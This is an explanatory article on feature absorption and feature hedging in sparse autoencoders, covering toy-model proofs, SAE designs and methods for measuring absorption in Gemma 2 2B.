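# Feature absorption and feature hedging in sparse autoencoders

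## What sparse autoencoders are meant to recover

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. Since 2023, SAEs have been one of the main tools for analyzing language models in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

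Two systematic errors weaken the match between concepts and an SAE's units, called latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term feature absorption for cases where the latent for a general concept fails to fire because the latent for a more specific concept already carries the general concept's direction. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) described feature hedging, in which a latent takes in part of a correlated concept because the SAE lacks the capacity to represent both separately.

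### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied activations with 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An individual entry, or neuron, often doesn't correspond to a single concept. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

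SAEs start from another assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. A feature, on this view, is a concept that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations, and the directions of all the features present simply add up:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features on most tokens. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the sum at the token "Canada" might contain directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The evidence for the hypothesis is good but partial. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a direction to an activation can steer a model's output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, separates a weak version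 of the hypothesis (some concepts are directions) from a strong one (all are), and cites work showing that the strong version is false for some models.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap somewhat, which is called superposition. They trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning present much of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

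The overlap causes errors only when several features are present together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with three feature directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120° to each other, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves t, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish it from the activation with no features present.

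### Encoder, decoder and loss

When features outnumber dimensions, recovering them all requires a method that can find more directions than dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding directions in data, finds at most one per dimension. An SAE can find more because its builder chooses its width, the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Nobody knows how many features the network has, so the chosen width may not equal that number.

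An SAE handles an activation in three steps. Its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with one direction per latent and adds a bias, which gives each latent a score. A nonlinearity then sets the low scores to zero, and the latents whose values remain above zero are the ones that fire. The decoder multiplies the value of each firing latent by that latent's decoder direction, sums the results and adds a fixed offset. In symbols:

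z = σ(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E is the encoder matrix, with one row per latent, b holds the encoder biases, σ is the nonlinearity and z is the list of latent values. The columns of D are the decoder directions, which make up the dictionary. The decoder bias c is a fixed offset added to the output, and many designs, including this one, also subtract it from the input. x̂ is the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues forced each latent to use the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, but most later SAEs let the two differ, so the direction that makes a latent fire can differ from the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

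Training adjusts all these numbers to make one quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The average of this distance over the training data is the reconstruction loss. The second term is a penalty S on codes that use many latents, with a weight λ that the builder sets. Training uses no labels. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire per input. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 to 200 as the typical L0 range for SAEs on language models.

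### Four ways to set L0

The common designs differ in the nonlinearity and in the penalty, and therefore in how they fix L0.

| Design | Latents that fire | Penalty in the loss | What sets L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | all with a score above zero | λ × the sum of latent values | λ, by trial and error |
| TopK | the k highest scores on each activation | none | k, on every input |
| BatchTopK | the n × k highest scores in a batch of n activations | none | k, on average over the batch |
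| JumpReLU | all with a score above a learned threshold, one per latent | λ × the number of firing latents | λ, by trial and error |

L1 is the oldest of these in work on language models. The number of firing latents changes in jumps, so it doesn't provide a useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty instead penalizes the size of the latent values, which also pulls them below their correct values. Suppose that the correct value of a latent is 2 and that λ is 0.1. The loss is then (2 − z)² + 0.1z, which is smallest at z = 1.95. L1 SAEs usually also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without making fewer latents fire, by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions to match.

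Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only the k highest scores, so L0 is set directly. They also added an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, which have stopped firing. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) applied the limit to the whole batch instead of to each activation, reasoning that some tokens carry more information than others. Their SAE used one latent on some activations and more than 80 on others. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, so the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

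Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, kept a penalty but applied it to the number of latents that fire rather than to their values. That number has no useful gradient, so they used an approximate one near the threshold. A JumpReLU threshold removes weak false positives and leaves values above it unchanged, which avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe BatchTopK and JumpReLU as nearly equivalent and as the state of the art. All four designs push toward sparsity, through either a penalty or a hard limit.

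### A forward pass by hand

Take an activation space with two dimensions and two features: "starts with S", with direction (0.6, 0.8), and "plural", with direction (0.8, −0.6). The directions have length 1 and stand at right angles. Suppose that on the token "stones" the first feature has strength 2 and "plural" has strength 1. The activation is

x = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0).

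Both entries of this vector depend on both features, so neither neuron stands for a concept, even though there is no superposition here.

Now give an SAE two latents. Let each use one of the feature directions in both its encoder and its decoder, set all biases to zero and let the nonlinearity remove negative scores. The scores are

- latent 1: 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2.0
- latent 2: 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0

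These are the strengths of the two features. The decoder adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to 1 × (0.8, −0.6) and reconstructs the activation, (2.0, 1.0), without error. On the token "still", which starts with S but is not plural, the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Latent 1 again scores 2.0 and latent 2 scores 0, so only latent 1 fires. This is the ideal behavior, in which each feature has its own latent that fires when and only when the feature is present.

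Training can find this ideal under favourable conditions. In their absorption paper, Chanin and colleagues built activations from four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, each occurring independently. An L1 SAE with four latents, trained on these activations, recovered each feature in its own latent. But if a TopK limit allowed only one latent per activation, the correct weights above would return (1.2, 1.6) for "stones", with a squared error of 1, and training could reduce that error only by making the weights incorrect.

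### Relations between features, and tests of a latent

Features in real text are rarely independent. Two features form a parent and child when the child is present only if the parent is. For example, a feature for the word "short" is a child of a feature for tokens that start with S. Correlation is a weaker relationship, in which the presence of one feature changes the probability of another. If a feature appears on 20% of the tokens where a second feature is present and on 10% of the rest, the two are positively correlated. Features can also be negatively correlated, as "Harry Potter" and "French poetry" probably are.

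Researchers often judge whether a latent tracks a concept by comparing it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activations. A probe for "starts with S", for example, is trained on tokens whose first letters are known. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in randomly initialized networks.

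Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a latent works as a classifier. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens, 90 of which start with S, and the text contains 120 tokens that start with S. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 90/100 or 0.90. Recall is the share of true cases on which the latent fires, here 90/120 or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.82, and is high only when both are high.

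One of the latents that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, so its precision was far above chance. But its recall was imperfect. In randomly drawn examples, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues noted that such gaps often occur because another latent fires instead.

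Precision and recall describe only when a latent fires. To test whether the latent affects the network's output, researchers ablate it by setting its value to zero or subtracting its contribution from the activation, then measure what changes. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fired on apostrophes, the main effect was to lower the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected for a latent involved in writing "let's".

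### True features and the choice of sparsity

With synthetic data, researchers choose the feature directions, decide which features are present in each sample and add them up, so they can compare the SAE's dictionary with the true one. The standard model in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and with hierarchies like the one linking "golden retriever" to "dog" and "dog" to "animal". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the true feature closest to it in direction and compute the latent's F1 score against that feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic model to test other measures of SAE quality, because that quality can be calculated directly only in synthetic models.

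Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, and the existence of such features is a hypothesis. Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The answer affects how much an SAE's errors matter.

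Researchers had no true features to train towards, so they optimized for sparsity instead. Sparsity was a reasonable choice because superposition works only if features are sparse, and a long list of feature strengths can be recovered from a much shorter activation only if most of the strengths are zero. But sparsity is a proxy for interpretability, and a sparser SAE isn't always more interpretable. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE in which one latent fires per input. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly at an L0 of 1 by giving each possible activation its own latent, but it would explain nothing.

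Practical SAEs are far from that extreme, but they also show a gap between proxy and goal. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and found that better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably improve performance on the tasks people want SAEs for. This is partly because an SAE can sometimes lower its L0, with no loss of reconstruction, by switching off a latent that should fire.

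## Why a sparsity penalty produces feature absorption

The word "short" starts with S, so the activation at that token contains the directions of both a parent feature, "starts with S", and a child feature, "short". An SAE with a separate latent for each feature fires two latents here. But a single latent can produce the same reconstruction if its decoder direction is the sum of the two feature directions. The SAE then fires one fewer latent, and the latent for "starts with S" does not fire on "short".

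### Encoder and decoder before and after

Chanin and colleagues define absorption by comparing the two latents with the ideal solution:

| Latent | Ideal: fires on | Ideal: adds | Absorption: fires on | Absorption: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | all words that start with S | "starts with S" | words that start with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| "short" | "short" | "short" | "short" | "short" + "starts with S" |

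Absorption changes the parent latent's encoder, so that the latent no longer activates when the child feature is present, and adds the parent's direction to the child latent's decoder direction. The parent latent's decoder direction and the child latent's encoder stay the same.

Absorption is hard to notice from the parent's latent alone. The latent fires only on words that start with S, so its precision is perfect and its strongest examples look clean, but its recall is lower because it misses words like "short". The reconstruction still contains the information that "short" starts with S, which now comes from a latent that seems to be about something else.

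### The proof

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss of an L1 SAE. Let d₁ be the direction of the parent and d₂ the direction of the child. Both have length 1, they stand at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The SAE has no biases and sets negative scores to zero. A number δ between 0 and 1 controls how much of the parent's direction the child's latent has absorbed:

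- latent 1 (parent): encoder d₁ − δd₂, decoder d₁
- latent 2 (child): encoder d₂, decoder d₂ + δd₁

At δ = 0 these are the ideal weights, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete. If only the parent is present, the activation is d₁. Latent 1 then scores 1, latent 2 scores 0, and the reconstruction is d₁. If both features are present, the activation is d₁ + d₂. Latent 2 scores 1, and the score of latent 1 is

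(d₁ − δd₂) · (d₁ + d₂) = 1 − δ.

The reconstruction is therefore

(1 − δ)d₁ + (d₂ + δd₁) = d₁ + d₂.

The child feature cannot occur without the parent, so no other case needs checking. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so δ can affect the loss only through the sparsity penalty.

Let p₁₁ be the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that the parent is present alone. The latent values sum to 2 − δ when both are present and to 1 when the parent is alone, so the average L1 cost is

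p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

This penalty falls steadily as δ grows. In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues use, the parent is present on 25% of activations and the child on 5%, which gives p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. Before weighting by λ, the penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. Changing λ changes the size of this reduction in the total loss but not its sign, so even a very small λ favors absorption.

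Part of this saving comes from the decoder direction d₂ + δd₁, which grows from length 1 to length √2. L1 SAEs usually rule that out. With the length fixed at 1, latent 2 has to take the value √(1 + δ²) to make the same contribution, and the cost becomes

p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀.

The square root grows more slowly than δ, so the penalty still falls as δ increases to 1, where it is 0.05 × 1.414 + 0.20, or about 0.271. Nearly three fifths of the original reduction remains.

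The proof follows a single path through the possible weights, with two features at right angles. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows more generally that, with an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length 1, no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only while another fires. Giving a parent and child feature a latent each is not even a local optimum at any nonzero angle between their directions, so some small change to the weights lowers the loss. Separate latents for independent features are stable because each feature varies over its full range while the other is absent, whereas "Labrador" is always zero when "dog" is absent.

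Absorption removes this instability. Once the "dog" latent stops firing on labradors, the two latents never fire together, and Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive latents are stable if each is silent at least half the time. These results concern the best possible latent values for each activation, which a real encoder may not be able to compute. Still, Dorrell tested 3,700 latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found no pair that broke the rule on text like the SAE's training data.

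### The four-feature experiment

The L1 SAE that recovered four independent features was the control in an experiment on hierarchy. Feature 0 was present 25% of the time, and the other three were each present 5% of the time.

The one change Chanin and colleagues made for the second run was that feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, still on 5% of activations. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing when feature 1 was present. The decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became a sum of both features. The latents for features 2 and 3, which remained independent, were still correct.

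The comparison shows that the hierarchy is the cause, because the features were equally frequent in both runs. It also rules out a shortage of latents, since the SAE had one for every feature. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern with a larger tree of features in 20 dimensions. In their standard SAE, the latent for a parent feature did not activate whenever one of its child features was present.

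Even when the loss favors absorption, training may not produce it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 L1 SAEs on 256 features embedded in 64 dimensions, with anywhere from none to all of the features in parent–child pairs. No SAE recovered all the features, and no latent merged two features as theory predicts. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the share of latents firing was 10 to 28 times too high, and most latents pointed far from any true feature.

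This is weak evidence against absorption, because the SAEs did no better when none of the features were paired, so the failure was not specific to hierarchies. It may be specific to the plain L1 design in heavy superposition. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) tested several designs on 1,000 synthetic features in 768 dimensions. Their L1 SAE recovered none of the features to within a cosine similarity of 0.95, while their TopK SAE recovered about 85%. The proof and the small experiments establish which way the sparsity penalty pushes, but that push doesn't matter if the SAE fails to find the features at all.

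### Partial absorption

In the proof, both features always have strength 1, so the child's latent can supply exactly the right amount of the parent's direction. Real features presumably vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent vary, the parent's latent no longer went fully silent in every case:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Value of parent's latent | Value of child's latent |
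|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. The numbers make sense if the decoder directions have length 1. A child's latent with value 1.27 that supplies 1.00 of the child's direction must also supply about 0.78 of the parent's, since √(1.27² − 1) ≈ 0.78. At parent strength 1.00 the parent's latent adds the missing 0.22, and at 0.90 it adds the missing 0.12. At 0.75 nothing is missing, so the parent's latent is zero. This arrangement still has a smaller sparsity penalty than the ideal one, since at full strength the two values sum to 1.49 instead of 2.

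The child's latent probably absorbs 0.78 rather than the average strength of 1 because the parent's latent can correct only for absorbing too little. Latent values can't be negative, so the parent's latent can add more of the parent feature but can't subtract any.

Partial absorption also appears when the hierarchy has exceptions. In another run, feature 1 (the child) occurred with feature 0 (the parent) in 95% of cases and alone in 5%. When both were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00. The child's latent fired at 1.05, so by the same calculation it had absorbed about 0.32 of the parent's direction.

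The weights from the proof show what limits absorption here. Let p₀₁ be the probability that the child is present alone. The activation is then d₂, latent 1 stays silent and latent 2 fires with value 1, so the reconstruction is d₂ + δd₁. It wrongly includes some of the parent's direction, and the squared error is δ². The part of the loss that depends on δ is now

p₀₁δ² − λp₁₁δ.

The first term is the added reconstruction error and the second is the saving in sparsity. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance

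δ* = λp₁₁ / (2p₀₁),

or 1 if this comes to more than 1, since at δ = 1 the parent's latent is already silent and has nothing more to save.

If the parent is present 95% of the time that the child is, p₁₁ is 19 times p₀₁ and δ* is 9.5λ. A penalty weight of 0.02 then gives δ* = 0.19, and absorption is complete once λ reaches about 0.105. Absorption increases with the sparsity penalty, and a stricter hierarchy lowers the penalty needed to produce it. Training results are consistent with at least the direction of this effect. In a similar toy run, a fourfold increase in the L1 coefficient was enough to silence the parent's latent whenever the child was present.

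The formula illustrates only this one family of weights. Like the proof, it omits biases, so it would wrongly predict a little absorption for independent features. An adjustable decoder bias cancels the small incentive to absorb, which fits Dorrell's finding that independent features are stable.

### Why a limit on the number of latents has the same effect

A TopK or BatchTopK SAE does not penalize large latent values, so the L1 argument does not carry over directly. The incentive for absorption comes from the limit on how many latents can be active. If one latent can reconstruct both the parent and the child, the SAE can activate another latent for some other feature, which lowers the reconstruction loss.

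Chanin and colleagues tested this with 12 features at right angles and a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2. The parent was present 40% of the time, the child was present in 60% of those cases, and each of the other ten features was present 15% of the time. A latent for every feature would therefore need an average of

0.40 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14

firings per activation, which is more than the limit allows. The SAE would have to omit 0.14 firings on average, each at a squared error of 1. Under full absorption, either the parent's latent or the child's fires, but never both. The average is then 0.40 + 1.50 = 1.90, so everything fits and the error is zero. The trained SAE showed a clear absorption pattern.

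The experiment depends on k being between 1.90 and 2.14. With k = 3, both solutions would reconstruct every feature and have the same loss. In a language model, though, an extra slot is probably always useful, because no practical SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly. The experiment's k was also lower than the true number of features per activation, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes BatchTopK latents mix correlated features, which is hedging. The toy model therefore does not test absorption separately from hedging.

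A JumpReLU penalty, which counts firings, also rewards full absorption. In the four-feature model, the expected count for the parent and child falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the same numbers as for L1. The count drops only when the parent's latent stops firing, whereas the L1 penalty falls gradually with δ.

Tang and colleagues derive absorption from a loss with no sparsity penalty. They show that if an encoder can make one latent respond to every breed of dog, it can also make that latent respond to all breeds but one and give the remaining breed its own latent. They also show that when a latent responds to several features, training can get stuck at a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement. This explains how absorption can arise and persist, but not why training an SAE should favor it. In their setup, "dog" is also just the collection of its breeds, with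 no separate direction for the child's latent to absorb.

### Tied weights

Absorption makes each latent's encoder and decoder differ, so one possible remedy is to force them to be equal, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their early SAEs. In the four-feature model, an L1 SAE with tied weights recovers all four features despite the hierarchy. It also recovers ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions must overlap, although the reconstruction is not exact in that case.

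If the parent's latent uses d₁ in its decoder, tying the weights forces it to use d₁ in its encoder too. Its score is then 1 whenever the parent is present, with or without the child, because d₁ · d₂ = 0, so no bias or threshold can silence the latent only when the child is present. To do that, the latent would need an encoder direction that points partly away from d₂. With tied weights, its decoder would point the same way, and the latent would subtract some of the child's direction from the reconstruction of every word like "stone".

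This argument assumes that each latent fires based on its own score alone. Under a TopK limit, only the k latents with the highest scores fire, and absorption can occur even with tied weights. For example, suppose k = 1 and two tied latents have directions d₁ and (d₁ + d₂)/√2. When the parent is present alone, their scores are 1 and 0.71, so the parent's latent fires. When both features are present, the scores are 1 and 1.41, so the combined latent fires instead. Both reconstructions are exact, but the parent's latent does not fire whenever the child is also present. Tying the weights therefore works against absorption in the L1 toy model but does not prevent it in general.

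### Splitting and compound latents

Researchers knew about feature splitting before they described absorption. In splitting, a general latent in a narrow SAE is replaced in a wider one by several specific latents that together cover the same cases. For example, in an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for those starting with uppercase "L". Neither latent is misleading, and a researcher who wants to detect every token starting with L, in either case, can combine the two. The finer division may even be more useful for some purposes.

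Absorption leaves a latent that still looks general but has exceptions. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a latent for female names that fires on "Mary", "Jane" and "Sarah" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own latent. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "everything else". On that view, absorption and complete splitting differ in degree. If every female name had its own latent, the general latent would have nothing left to fire on and the split would be complete. But a few gaps in a general latent are harder to notice than its absence.

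Sparsity can also produce compound latents, such as one for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that an L1 penalty could make latents represent common combinations of features. If each image contains one of three colors and one of three shapes, and all six feature directions are at right angles, an SAE could use six latents with two active at a time, for an L1 penalty of 2 per image. It could also use nine latents, one per combination, with one active at a time, for a penalty of √2, or about 1.41.

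Compound latents do not require a hierarchy. A dictionary can have a "red triangle" latent even though neither red nor triangle implies the other. In absorption, the child is a real feature of the network, and its latent also includes the parent's direction, whereas "red triangle" may not correspond to any feature of the network. It is hard to tell from the activations alone whether it does, because a dictionary with compound latents and one with separate latents for color and shape both reconstruct every image exactly.

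Compound latents also need spare width, here nine latents instead of six. Dorrell shows that with unlimited latents, the optimal dictionary has one latent for each distinct direction in the data. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same activation, a single latent pointing straight at that activation could replace them with a lower L1 penalty, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. Independent features are stable against small changes to the weights, but they do not give the lowest penalty once latents are plentiful. Greater width thus encourages absorption, splitting and compound latents, but tends to reduce hedging.

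### Another use of the word

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature absorption" differently, to mean the collapse of several children into one shared parent direction. In its model, the parent "fruit" has direction v, and each child, such as "apple" or "pear", has direction v + αrᵢ. The vectors v and rᵢ have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal, and α sets how much a child differs from the parent. If k children are present in one activation, the activation is kv + αΣrᵢ, where the sum runs over those k children.

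Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to encode this activation when each firing latent costs λ:

- With one latent per child, k latents fire and the reconstruction is exact. The cost is λk.
- With a single latent for the parent, one latent fires with value k. It misses k individual parts, each with a squared length of α². The cost is α²k + λ.

The parent alone is at least as cheap when α²k + λ ≤ λk, which gives the boundary

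λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

For α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 with two children present and 0.375 with three, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of children grows. With one child present, the parent alone never gives a lower loss.

This differs from the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe. In their account, the child's latent remains active while the parent's stops firing, the reconstruction stays exact, and any positive penalty is enough to cause absorption if the hierarchy is strict. In *HiPACE*, the parent's latent remains active, the reconstruction loses the differences between the children, and the penalty has to exceed a threshold. The boundary does not apply to "short", since the token contains only one such child. *HiPACE* also starts from a different dictionary. Its child latents already include the parent's direction, so Zhang and colleagues' uncollapsed dictionary is one that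 Chanin and colleagues would regard as fully split.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their theorem does not predict the skipped cases that Chanin and colleagues measure. They attribute these cases to "L1 hedging dynamics", but the proof above requires only a hierarchy and a sparsity penalty.

The evidence for the collapse itself is mixed. Costs calculated directly on synthetic data matched the predicted boundary to within 15% in all 30 settings, which mostly confirms the algebra. TopK SAEs trained on such data changed strategy within one slot of the predicted limit in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues' preregistered test on the language model Pythia-160M failed, with a correlation of +0.41 where they had required −0.6 or lower. They later developed a measure of whole families of concepts, which gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers on families they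 had not used to develop it.

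## Detecting absorption in language models

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so to detect absorption they need a concept whose presence they can check on every input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, which is easy to label. Every word that starts with S is a possible child of "starts with S".

### The spelling task

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the model's activations. The test words were vocabulary tokens made only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt gave solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". Gemma 2 2B did this reliably for tokens of all lengths, although its accuracy at spelling whole words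 fell as they got longer.

Chanin and colleagues took the activation at the word itself, here "dog", and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the other 20% for testing. Each probe serves as a reference. Its predictions show for which words the first letter can be read from the activation, and its direction is an estimate of the feature's direction.

They then looked for the SAE latent that represented each first letter, such as "starts with S". For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe (the dot product after scaling both directions to length 1). One latent, or at most a couple, stood out for each letter. A second method gave nearly identical results. It trains a classifier to rely on as few latents as possible and keeps the one with the largest weight.

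No SAE matched the probe's F1 score. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, with rare letters like Z doing best at the lowest L0.

A single latent could in principle do as well as the probe. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent with a simple ReLU nonlinearity fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Linear probes and JumpReLU latents have the same kind of boundary, so the gap between latent and probe comes from what training rewards. The probe was trained with labels and the SAE was not, so some gap is expected, and low recall alone doesn't demonstrate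 absorption.

### Latents 6510 and 1085

In the clearest case, latent 6510 of a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 appears to detect "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

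The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation times this similarity, so latent 1085 adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to "short" as latent 6510 adds to other S words.

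This shows that the direction is present in the latent, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25 letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activation so that the ablation was the only change to the model. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5.

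Latent 1085 might have mattered because of some part of its direction other than the component it shares with the probe. To test this, they removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the ablation with what was left. The effect disappeared, even though the removal leaves about 99% of the decoder direction's length (√(1 − 0.12²), since the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.12). The small component shared with the probe therefore accounts for the effect, and the rest of the latent's direction is irrelevant to the first letter.

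Chanin and colleagues also tried to make the model name a wrong letter by setting the true letter's latent to zero and raising another letter's latent to its usual value. In the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but the model's answer switched completely for some words and didn't change at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting an already inactive latent to zero does nothing, but other causes are possible.

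### The absorption rate

To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which they compute for each letter as follows:

1. Find the main latents. Train a classifier on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. Each further latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03 joins the main latents.
2. Collect the test words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
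3. For each of these words, estimate the effect of ablating each latent. The estimate uses integrated gradients, an approximation that is cheaper than running every ablation.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

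The first step prevents ordinary feature splitting from being counted as absorption. For example, the separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" both become main latents, so neither can count as absorbing the other's words.

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words that start with S, the main latent fails to activate on 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 pass step 4. The absorption rate is 60/1,000, or 6%. The other 90 misses also lower the main latent's recall, but the method does not explain them. Several latents may jointly represent the first letter of those words, or the SAE may have failed to reconstruct it at all.

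Chanin and colleagues chose the three thresholds by manual inspection and describe each as the rough midpoint of a range that gives similar results: 0.01 to 0.05 for the rise in F1, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine similarity and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect. In layers 0 to 3, they also compared the correct letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of the average wrong letter. This raised the absorption rates slightly but barely changed the shape of the results. These checks are reassuring for Gemma 2 2B, but the ablation threshold may not transfer to other models because it is in units of the model's output scores, and a difference of 1.0 may be large in one model and small in another.

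The method probably undercounts absorption. It excludes words where the main latent fires even weakly, so it misses the partial absorption that appeared in the toy models. It also excludes words where two latents absorb the direction together.

The ablation test also stops working in later layers. Around layer 18 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, attention, which moves information between tokens, copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt. Ablating a latent at the word's position then has little effect on the answer, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues therefore limited their analysis to layers 0 to 17, although they expected absorption to occur in later layers too.

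### The SAEBench score

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the method for *SAEBench* and removed these limits. They replaced ablation with a measure of each latent's contribution to the probe direction, which needs no spelling prompt and works in every layer. They also allowed partial absorption and any number of absorbing latents. In some SAEs they had inspected by hand, most cases of absorption were partial or involved multiple latents.

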